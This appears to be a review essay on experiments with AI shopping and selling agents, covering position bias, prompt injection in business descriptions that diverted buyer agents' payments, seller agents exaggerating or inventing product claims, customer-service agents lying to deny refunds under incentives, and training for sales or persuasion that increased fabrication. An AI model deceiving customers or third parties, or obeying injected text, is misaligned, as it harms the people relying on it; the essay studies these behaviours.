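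Bansal and colleagues found much less position bias. When they changed the order of three identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small open model Qwen3-4B had a severe bias. It chose the last business on the list 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors.

Both experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models alone cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the task. In ACES, the agent must choose from eight listings in a single step. In Magentic Marketplace, it can write to all three businesses and then choose among their replies, so the order of the replies may matter instead of the order of the list. A test with three options and few trials could also miss a moderate bias.

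### Labels, ratings and small price cuts

Agents in ACES were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored". If a product would normally win 10% of the choices, the label reduced this to 8.9% with Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues' chatbots often recommended sponsors' expensive flights, but the company running those chatbots had suggested favouring sponsors, whereas in ACES the label was only a fact about the listing. Advertising can still pay, because an advertisement usually buys a better position too, and for Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 being in the top row raised a product's chances far more than the label lowered them.

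An "Overall Pick" label raised the same 10% to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6%. An agent has some reason to trust the label, since the shop awards it and a seller cannot simply type it into a description. But a shop that gave the label to whichever product earned it the highest commission could steer a large share of Gemini's purchases, even if no seller made a false claim.

Ratings are easier for a seller to influence. Raising a product's rating by 0.1 stars increased its share of choices from 10% to 15.4% with Sonnet 4 and to 20.3% with GPT-4.1. If the buyer agent is GPT-4.1, a small seller could gain more from a few dozen fake five-star reviews than from a large price cut.

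A 1% price increase reduced the agents' purchases of a product with a small market share by an estimated 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers. But some models overlooked small differences. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 63.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 9.3% and Sonnet 4 just 0.5%. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Sonnet 4 28.7%, while the two Gemini models always chose it.

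Missing a 1% discount costs the buyer almost nothing, but it means an honest seller cannot count on winning orders with a small price cut. The models sometimes identified the cheaper product but gave odd reasons for rejecting it, saying that the price might be a display error or that the "standard" price was preferable.

### Rewriting the title

Sellers can also reword their listings. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller agent, running on GPT-4.1, a screenshot of the shop, the features of one product and the sales of all eight products. They asked it to rewrite that product's title to appeal to the buyer agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then reran the same 200 shopping trips with the new title.

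The rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Sonnet 4 was buying, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer model, it made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, it added between 9 and 23.6 points.

In one successful case, a desk mat gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The best-selling titles put the main features first, so the seller agent suggested moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward and adding "large". This is ordinary good copywriting, although "large" is debatable for a mat two feet wide.

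Puerto and colleagues found that rewriting listings hardly ever helped, in apparent contrast to the ACES result. However, the seller agent in ACES could see which rivals were selling well to that particular buyer model and imitate them, while theirs could not. A seller in a real marketplace may not know its rivals' sales, but it can try different titles and keep the one that sells best. Allouah and colleagues let only one seller rewrite its title, and only once. They point out that repeated attempts could increase the gain and that rivals doing the same could reduce it.

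A desk mat gained 21.8 points of market share after a truthful rewrite of its listing, so the buyer agent's choice depends heavily on wording. This is a problem for buyers even when nobody lies, because the product itself had not changed.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Agents also shop for software. An agent answering a question about the weather may have to choose among several data services that it knows only by their names and descriptions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to the descriptions, with no change to the tools themselves, made GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often. Most of the other models tested were small.

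*BiasBusters* (2025) offers a way to measure such preferences. It defines tool-selection bias as a systematic tendency to favour certain tools for reasons unrelated to their relevance or usefulness for the task. To detect it, the researchers group together K tools that can all answer the same question, and compare how often a model uses each one with an even split. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps:

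½ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

Here p₁ is the share of questions for which the model uses the first tool, and so on. If a model divides its questions among three weather services 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is about 0.27, so 27% of its choices would have to change to make the split even. A model that always uses the same service scores 0.67, the maximum for three options. GPT-4o would score the same for its choices among proposals when it took the first every time.

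The researchers calculate these shares over all possible orders of the list, so a tool cannot score well merely because it tends to come first. They measure the effect of position separately. Shuffling the list removes the advantage of being first but not a model's bias toward a particular name or description, so the two biases need different remedies.

As long as three services are equally good, an agent that always uses the same one serves its principal as well as one that splits its choices evenly. People do the same with supermarkets. But once a seller knows that agents prefer its service, it can raise the price or let quality slip, and it will keep some of its customers because they did not choose it for its price or quality.

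### False awards and hidden instructions

Sellers can exploit position, speed and good copywriting without lying. To test what lying could add, Bansal and colleagues put five kinds of manipulation in business descriptions: fake awards, invented reviews, warnings that rival restaurants were unsafe, and a milder and a stronger form of prompt injection, which is text written so that a model mistakes it for an instruction.

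The results depended heavily on the buyer's model:

| Buyer's model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger form diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Often captured all payments |
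| GPT-OSS-20b | Awards and reviews increased payments | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Awards and reviews increased payments | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

Model size does not fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o was a leading commercial model not long before. Based on the table, the same false text could gain a seller anything from nothing to the entire market, depending on which models its customers use. A seller that does not know which models they use can still test whether the text works, as long as the penalty for getting caught is small.

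The good results deserve some caution because each model faced only a handful of fixed texts, and a determined seller could try hundreds and keep whichever worked. The false claims were also fairly easy to dismiss, because no customer had asked for an award-winning restaurant. Restaurant B's claim to have a gluten-free menu is harder to dismiss because the customer requires one, so a buyer agent that ignores boasts can still believe a false answer to its own question.

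### A candle for $6

The most recent test, run on 14 and 15 November 2026, used current models and a simpler trick. Slobodan Manic, who writes for the publication No Hacks, had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose Christmas presents from the catalogues of invented shops. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* describes the results. In 3,240 of the trials, the catalogue contained a fake bargain with a perfect 5.0 rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price a quarter or a fifth of normal. One was a $6 candle with 39,000 reviews, listed next to similar candles for $24 to $40.

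The models bought the fake in 1,202 trials, or 37%. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought it in 360 trials, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 bought it in 216, or 60%. The other models ranged from 16% for Gemini 4 Argon to 57% for a Claude Sonnet model, so Opus's result does not extend to Anthropic's models in general.

One practitioner ran this test, and it has not been peer reviewed. The shops were invented and no money changed hands. Manic also ran the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which may have further checks. The 37% therefore doesn't estimate how often real shopping agents get cheated. The differences between models and between instructions are more useful, because every model faced the same kind of bait.

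The bait works on an agent that weighs price and ratings in the ordinary way. With the price sensitivity that Allouah and colleagues estimated for Sonnet 4, cutting a product's price to a fifth multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 14, before counting the perfect rating. That price is far outside the range they tested, so the number is only a rough guide. But it suggests that, to avoid the candle, an agent has to recognize a sufficiently good offer as evidence of fraud, which takes more than better arithmetic. The models that once rejected a 1% discount as a pricing error applied a similar idea to a discount too small to be suspicious.

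The models were more likely to buy the fake when the customer asked for quality or value. They bought it 19% of the time when Manic asked only for a product, 40% when he asked for the best one, and 53% when he asked for the best value. They also chose the fake more often when it came first in the list, 65% of the time compared with 34% otherwise. That gap is much larger than the one Bansal and colleagues found for the leading models of 2025, although here too the agent had to choose from a catalogue in one step.

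In 315 trials, some of the models said the offer looked suspicious, but in 137 of those they bought it anyway. Models asked the user a question before buying ten times, but never about the price.

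## Do seller agents mislead buyers when told only to win?

Manic wrote the listing for the $6 candle himself. The most thorough test of what seller agents write on their own is *Toolflation*, which Tang and colleagues ran in September 2026. Their only instruction to agents on five current models was to get their product selected more often. All five came to overstate what their products could do, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated enough to harm buyers.

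### A market of real tools

The products were scrapers, programs that copy data from websites. Tang and colleagues took ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from Apify, an online store for such programs. The ten Amazon tools are all described as sources of Amazon data, but they do different jobs. Two return full product details, three return search results, two cover bestseller lists, two collect reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

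In each question, a buyer asks for one field of data, such as a product's bestseller rank or an account's follower count. The market covers 30 Amazon products and 30 Instagram accounts, with 12 fields for each, so there are 360 questions per platform. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product and account and recorded which questions it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92%, the second best 83%, and four answered none. Each platform has four weak tools, which answer fewer than 10% of the questions. An agent picking Amazon tools at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that always picked a working tool, where one existed, would succeed 98% of the time. On Instagram, the figures are 35% and 94%.

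The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer started a fresh session, read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each in random order, and called one tool. The researchers looked up whether that tool would have answered the question.

Each tool had a seller agent. Before every round, the agent received the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real record of its output. It also saw every rival's current description and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. It never saw the buyers' questions and had no memory of earlier rounds. Its assigned goal was to be selected more often in the next round, and it could rewrite its description or keep it. Its instructions did not mention exaggeration or honesty.

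The 20 markets covered every combination of five seller models, two buyer agents and two platforms. Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, and 19 rounds of rewriting followed.

### Counting claims

Tang and colleagues counted three things in each description. Claimed fields are all the fields the description says the tool returns. Unsupported claims are claimed fields missing from the output record the seller was shown. Overclaimed fields are claimed fields that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts.

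Take an invented listing that promises price, star rating, brand, bestseller rank and stock level:

| Claimed field | In the seller's record? | Products it works for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | 30 of 30 | Sound |
| Star rating | Yes | 27 of 30 | Sound |
| Brand | Yes | 9 of 30 | Overclaimed |
| Bestseller rank | No | 18 of 30 | Unsupported |
| Stock level | No | 0 of 30 | Unsupported and overclaimed |

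This listing has five claimed fields, two unsupported claims and two overclaimed fields. The seller agent made an honest mistake about the brand, because its record contained one and the agent could not know that most products lack it. The claim about bestseller rank is mostly true, but the agent had no evidence for it. Unsupported claims therefore measure a seller's honesty, while overclaimed fields measure its accuracy.

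One record is weak evidence, though, since a field may be missing only because the sample product didn't have it. Two tools never returned a usable record, so every field their sellers named counted as unsupported. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions already contained an average of 0.5 unsupported claims, so a seller model with a count near that hasn't necessarily lied.

Gemini 3.8 Flash read the descriptions and listed the claimed fields, which is a concern because it was also one of the seller models. Claude Opus 5 checked a random sample of its work and agreed with 97% of its decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

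### Four mild cases and a severe one

Overclaiming increased in all 20 markets. The vendors' Amazon descriptions had 0.4 overclaimed fields on average. By the last five rounds, that average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Instagram, the average rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 under those first four models, and to 4.4 under Gemini.

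The models differed more in honesty. On Amazon, the same four models ended with 0.5 to 0.7 unsupported claims per description, barely more than the vendors' original descriptions had. They mostly added fields from their records, but did not remove the vendors' unsupported claims. When Gemini was the seller, about half of all claims were missing from the record it could see.

The table shows how often buyers picked a tool that could answer their question, first with the vendors' descriptions and then in the last five rounds under each seller model. A range covers repeated runs with the same buyer agent.

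| Who wrote the listings | Amazon, Claude Code buying | Amazon, Codex buying | Instagram, Claude Code buying | Instagram, Codex buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 87–88% | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92–94% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26–34% | 29% | 40% | 40% |

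Under the four restrained models, buyers did better than before in 11 of 16 markets. A description that names its fields helps a buyer agent match the question to a tool, so some self-promotion helped everyone. These sellers also did not hide exaggeration in vague wording. Phrases such as "all fields", which the main count ignores, were rarer under all four models than in the vendors' text.

Under Gemini, average success on Amazon fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, almost the same as choosing at random.

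### From copied wording to random choice

In the market where Gemini sold to Claude Code, the seller agent misled buyers about the database of sellers' contact details, which cannot answer any of the 360 questions. No buyer picked the database with its vendor's honest description. The seller first described it more fully and added some keywords, but this brought no orders. By round four, it was presenting the database as a product scraper, using the opening sentence and list of fields from the real product scrapers, and ten buyers picked it. Later, up to 53 picked it in a single round. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and each time the orders stopped until it copied the product scrapers again.

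Other sellers did the same. In one round, six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence as the product scraper they had copied. Similarity between descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, measured as the number of distinct words two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words in both together.

Once the descriptions were nearly identical, the buyers could no longer tell which tools worked, and they took the first one on the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. An agent that ignored position would pick the first tool 10% of the time, and buyers in the other markets picked it 8% to 25% of the time. Because each question came with a new random order, choosing by position amounted to choosing at random. Weak tools won between a quarter and two fifths of the choices, compared with the two fifths expected from random choice, since four of the ten tools were weak.

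The buyer agents' preference for the first tool is hard to fault, because it appeared mainly after the sellers had made all ten tools indistinguishable, when the first was as good a guess as any. By contrast, Allouah and colleagues found that agents paid more for a product because of its place on the page even when they could see better offers.

Success first fell well below its starting level between the second and eleventh rounds, depending on the market. In every case, unsupported claims had already exceeded the highest level in any of the other markets, within the first three rewrites. A marketplace that holds sample outputs could therefore detect the problem before its customers did.

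The best tool often lost business even when buyers were barely harmed. On Amazon, it started with about 63% of the choices and ended with 47% under Grok, 21% under DeepSeek and 11% under Gemini. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller model, it ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Buyers using Codex still succeeded 83% of the time, the same rate as the second-best tool, which suggests that most had switched to it. The seller of the best tool lost nearly all of these customers, but their success rate fell by only six percentage points, so a measure of consumer welfare would hardly change.

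### One added sentence

Tang and colleagues reran two of the Amazon markets for ten rounds under different seller instructions, with Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns and not to claim fields it does not deliver. Another replaced the goal with a warning that the seller's revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected its tool. The table gives averages for rounds five to nine.

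| Instruction | Gemini: unsupported claims | Gemini: buyers' success | GPT-5.6 Sol: unsupported claims | GPT-5.6 Sol: buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy sentence added | 0.8 | 94% | 0.6 | 93% |
| Original | 3.9 | 41% | 0.5 | 92% |
| Revenue pressure | 5.4 | 30% | 0.5 | 92% |

With the added sentence, Gemini's listings served buyers better than the vendors' own listings. The model could evidently write accurate, useful descriptions but did not by default. Both changes had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

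This is an impressive result for one sentence, but the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions, and a vendor whose false claims bring in orders has little reason to add it. Such a sentence also doesn't always work. Tang and colleagues cite a simulated market in which merchant agents told to beat a rival invented product attributes even when told to be honest.

### How much of this would happen in a real store

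Besides holding prices equal and hiding reputations, the experiment did not let a buyer that picked a useless tool try another or remember the failure in its next session. In practice, an agent that received no answer would probably call a second tool, so the mistake would waste only one call. The 29% success rate reflects choices based on descriptions alone, and buyers would probably do better in a store with reviews.

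The market also put honest sellers of weak tools at an unusual disadvantage. None of the questions asked for sellers' contact details, so the contact database's seller had no customers to lose by describing it as something else. In a real store, some buyers would want those details, and they would stop finding the database once its seller called it a product scraper.

The results are also hard to extend to mixed markets, because every seller in a market ran on the same model. One exaggerating seller among nine restrained ones might take most of the orders, or the others might copy it, but the experiment didn't test this. Each model also ran inside its own developer's agent software, so part of the difference between models may come from the software. Severe exaggeration appeared only in Gemini 3.8 Flash, which behaved the same way on both platforms and with both buyers. This is strong evidence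 about that model but weak evidence about how common such models are. Most of the study's authors work at Google, so they had no obvious motive to make Google's model look bad.

### Advertising high quality and shipping low

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied a simpler lie: advertising a low-quality item as high quality. Ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times. Sellers could make a high-quality item for $4 or a low-quality one for $2, and could advertise either as high quality. The marketplace set the price at $8 for items advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. A high-quality item was worth $12 to the buyer, and a low-quality item $4.

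| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's surplus per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers could rate sellers after each purchase, but they could afford everything on offer and bought it all. No seller therefore lost an order because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues show that under these conditions, a seller interested only in profit should lie about every item in every round.

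The agents lied much less than that. On average, 45.8 of the 357 items sold in each run, or 13%, were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. For another set of runs under the same reputation system, Lei and colleagues report 131.6 deceptive items, or 26% of listings, but do not explain the difference.

The sellers may have passed up dishonest profits out of restraint, or because they calculated poorly. If every seller had spent its $18 budget on nine low-quality items each round and lied about all of them, the sellers would have earned $5,400 in total per run. If each had sold four high-quality items per round and described them honestly, they would have earned $1,600. They actually earned $1,234, less than they could have made honestly. Some caution was reasonable, because the instructions warned that buyers might not purchase everything and that good ratings might attract more buyers.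 Still, the sellers passed up honest profits too, so their failure to earn more by lying may not reflect restraint.

The lies were also less spontaneous than those in Tang and colleagues' markets, because the sellers' instructions came close to permitting deception, though they didn't ask for it. The instructions stated that sellers could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and included a worked example of the profit from doing so.

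In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers what they would do if the market were about to close for good. Every seller said it would switch to low quality. This is weaker evidence than the sales, because the question was hypothetical and the only alternative it offered was to "remain Honest", even though a seller could switch to low quality and label it correctly.

The same model made fewer deceptive sales when a lie could lose it money. In a second version of the market, a seller could back its claim with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A buyer who received the wrong quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A lie that a buyer challenged now lost the seller $2 instead of earning it $6. Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13% of all sales to 3%.

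In the market without warrants, sellers unexpectedly made far fewer deceptive sales under financial pressure than in the calm market. They made 7 to 10 per run when Lei and colleagues posted messages about rising fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within days. But the sellers in those runs could also message one another, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

### Denying a customer what she is owed

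Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* to distinguish lies from mistakes. Their agents handle customer service for companies such as retailers, airlines and insurers. In each scored case, a written rule entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to her card. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and they score the case only if the model answers correctly.

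The agent then talks to the customer, played by another language model, under one of three instructions. The honest version tells it to follow the policy. The incentive version gives it a business reason to refuse but doesn't mention lying. The third version orders it to deny the entitlement and gives examples of false excuses. A judge model counts a lie only if it can quote the agent's false words.

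Under the honest instruction, none of the 16 models for which Liu and colleagues report a figure lied in more than 2.1% of cases. Under the incentive, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from zero to about half across the 18 models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39% of cases, depending on how trusting the customer was, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52% to 54%. When ordered to lie, most models did so more than 80% of the time, but GPT-5.5 still never did.

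The refund cases gave the agent a stronger incentive than the goal Tang and colleagues set. The agent received a private warning that a cash refund would count against its record, with instructions to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". A human employee might well read that as a hint to lie. The count of lies is also broad, since it includes invented fees and deadlines as well as false denials. If it is limited to conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed, the average for the 15 models with stored transcripts falls from 22% to 15%, and their ranking stays much the same.

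Models lied about as often to suspicious customers as to trusting ones. Among the 11 models that lied most, the rate of lying was about 38% for both groups, even though suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. A model that weighed the chance of being caught, as in the deterrence inequality, would have lied less to suspicious customers. But the models never saw a customer's trust level and could only infer it from the customer's messages, so this is only mild evidence that they weren't weighing that chance.

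### Honesty toward people the agent never meets

In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent talks directly to the customer, whereas the buyers in Tang and colleagues' markets never talk to the seller agent. That agent can be helpful to its vendor and honest with him while its listing misleads buyers and the agents that work for them. Tang and colleagues argue that honesty toward such third parties is part of making AI systems safe, and that most honesty tests miss it because they check only whether the model is honest with whoever it is talking to.

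The benchmark in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal when dealing with an outside party. It records failures such as leaking that a woman selling her property is in a hurry, or giving in to an ultimatum. Five of its six categories are ways of failing the principal, and the sixth checks that the agent doesn't refuse everything. None of them covers deceiving the outside party.

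Tang and colleagues count only claims in which a seller agent promises a specific field missing from the record in front of it. Nobody expects an advertisement to be balanced, and a listing is an advertisement, but that excuses only praise for the product, not claims of this kind.

The two experiments tested models from the same five developers, so we can compare how the models treat customers and strangers. In the table, the lying rate covers the three levels of customer trust, and the number of unsupported claims covers the two buyer agents on Amazon.

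| Developer | Lies to customers under an incentive | Unsupported claims per listing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0–2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.5 (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 0% (GPT-5.5) | 0.5–0.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| xAI | 22–26% (Grok 4.3) | 0.6–0.7 (Grok 4.6) |
| DeepSeek | 52–54% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.6 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Google | 36–39% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 4.1–4.9 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well in both tests, and Google's did badly in both. But the DeepSeek model that lied to half of its customers is closely related to one that wrote restrained listings, and Grok's results differed between the tests in the same way, though by less. The comparison can't show that the two kinds of honesty are separate, because the model versions differ and the note about refunds put more pressure on the models than the goal of being selected did. Still, the results are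 a reason not to assume that a model that passes one test will pass the other.

### The model or the incentive

In all three experiments, some agents misled buyers without being told to, but there was less deception than a seller interested only in profit would choose. Tang and colleagues' sellers faced no penalty. Cheap-talk theory predicts that every claim will become uninformative under those conditions, but this happened with only one of the five models.

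Incentives clearly affect how often AI agents deceive. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models lied at a rate close to zero when they had no reason to, about 24% on average when they had an incentive, and 69% when ordered to. In *DecepEval* (2026), another test of AI agents, agents deceived more often in all three tasks when their instructions gave them a reason to. Lei and colleagues found that a credible penalty eliminated most of the deceptive sales.

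But the averages combine models that reacted very differently. GPT-5.5 never lied under any of the three instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of lying rose from 2% to about 53% to 86%. In the Amazon reruns, Gemini made between 0.8 and 5.4 unsupported claims per listing depending on the instruction, while GPT-5.6 Sol made between 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the deception needs an incentive, but the model determines how much deception a given incentive produces, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the blame. Since nearly every seller in a market wants more orders, differences in deception between sellers probably depend more on the model than on the incentive.

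A seller can therefore change how honest its listings are by updating the model behind its agent, even if the agent's instructions stay the same. Newer models are not always more honest. Under the same incentive, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied to 9% to 16% of customers, less than half the rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lied somewhat less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

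## Does training agents to win make them more deceptive?

The seller agents in Tang and colleagues' markets ran on models as their developers had released them, so only the instructions pushed them to win orders. A firm can also train its agent to sell. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the change remains even if the firm later rewrites the instructions.

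Developers usually train agents to win through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the number of orders won, and false claims win orders, training could make false claims more common without anyone asking for them. Testing this requires comparing the same model under the same instructions before and after training.

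### Bargaining over books and hats

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory taught small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and scored nothing without a deal. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own points as the reward.

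In one later negotiation with a person, the items had these values:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused. The agent then said it needed the hats but the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10, the maximum, and the person scored 6. Giving up the four books looked like a large concession, but they were worth no points to the agent. If it had asked only for the hats from the start, it would have had no worthless items left to concede, and the person might have held out for one of the hats. With one hat each, the agent would have scored 5 and the person 8.

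Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of such feigned interest but did not count them or compare their frequency before and after training. The agent in this example also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages. So the example shows that an agent can arrive at this trick by pursuing points, but not how much training contributed.

Training also helped less against people than against the practice partner. Against the imitator, the agent that trained and planned ahead averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.6, about the same as the imitator's 4.7. It bargained harder, but only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitator. Its toughness lowered people's average score from 5.8 against the imitator to 4.2, without raising its own.

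### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win sales makes its advertising less honest. The title alludes to an essay about destructive competition, and they use it to mean competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon, and 20 simulated customers each chose which pitch to buy from. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

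The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the pitch most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second, text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The model's instructions were to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained versions compete on 1,024 other products. A judge model, GPT-4o, checked each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation, using criteria based on the American law against deceptive sales practices. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the description didn't mention silicone.

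| Model and training method | Share of sales against the untrained version | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

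El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is absolute, meaning that Llama won 6.3 percentage points more than an even split. The deception figure is relative, a rise from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The two figures also come from different training methods, as the table shows.

A 14% rise from such a low base amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation between the judge's readings. GPT-4o read the pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one. The two models' counts differed in only one of the three readings.

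The better evidence comes from a second set of customers, whom El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. After training with text feedback for these customers, Llama won 57.1% of sales, and the average number of misleading pitches it made rose from 25 to 37. The judge's lowest count after training, 33, was above its highest count before, 29. The average number of misleading pitches rose for both models, under both training methods and with both sets of customers. These eight comparisons are not independent, because they share untrained models as baselines, but all eight are unlikely to have risen by chance.

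Deception did not reliably rise with sales, though. Qwen became more misleading with the biographical customers, but its sales barely rose. When it was trained with text feedback and sold to the demographic customers, it won 57.8% of sales but made only about one extra misleading pitch.

For elections, El and Zou report a 4.9-point gain in vote share, with relative rises of 22.3% in disinformation (from 5.7% to 7.0% of statements) and 12.5% in populist rhetoric (from 26.7% to 30.0%). For social media, they report a 7.5-point gain in engagement, with relative rises of 188.6% in disinformation (from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts) and 16.3% in encouragement of harmful behaviour (from 1.6% to 1.9%). But Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both training methods, and seven of the 20 measures of bad conduct fell with the demographic audience.

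### What the simulated customers could not do

The customers saw only the pitches and never received a product, so they couldn't discover that the silicone was invented, return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabricated information. To test whether the sales gains carry over to people, they collected 925 choices from 38 people. The trained Llama's descriptions won 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But those people couldn't check the claims either, so the test supports the simulation only as a model of first impressions.

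El and Zou also argue that simulated customers will become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. This is a fair point, but GPT-4o-mini is a poor stand-in for current buyer agents, the best of which resist some false claims.

Another problem is that the judge assessed whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to test whether the pitch itself was deceptive. In a check of 20 pitches, it agreed with human labels on 18. That error rate matters when the change to be measured is a fraction of a percentage point.

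### Rewarding persuasion directly

A newer experiment found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to argue as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether the prosecutor had made something up. Another language model acted as the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was how far that probability rose, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

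The untrained models raised a sceptical juror's probability estimate, which started at 10%, by 37 to 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of training, they raised it by 86 points, while fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

The deception carried over to a task the models had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house, where Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. A firm that trains an agent to persuade in one setting could therefore get an agent that is less honest in another.

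Several differences between the experiments could explain why this effect is so much larger than El and Zou's. El and Zou's models learned from the better of two pitches, in a single pass through the data, and were told to stay true to the description. Wei and colleagues rewarded their models over many rounds for every gain in the belief of a listener who was hard to convince. Their models fabricated less often when trained against a neutral juror.

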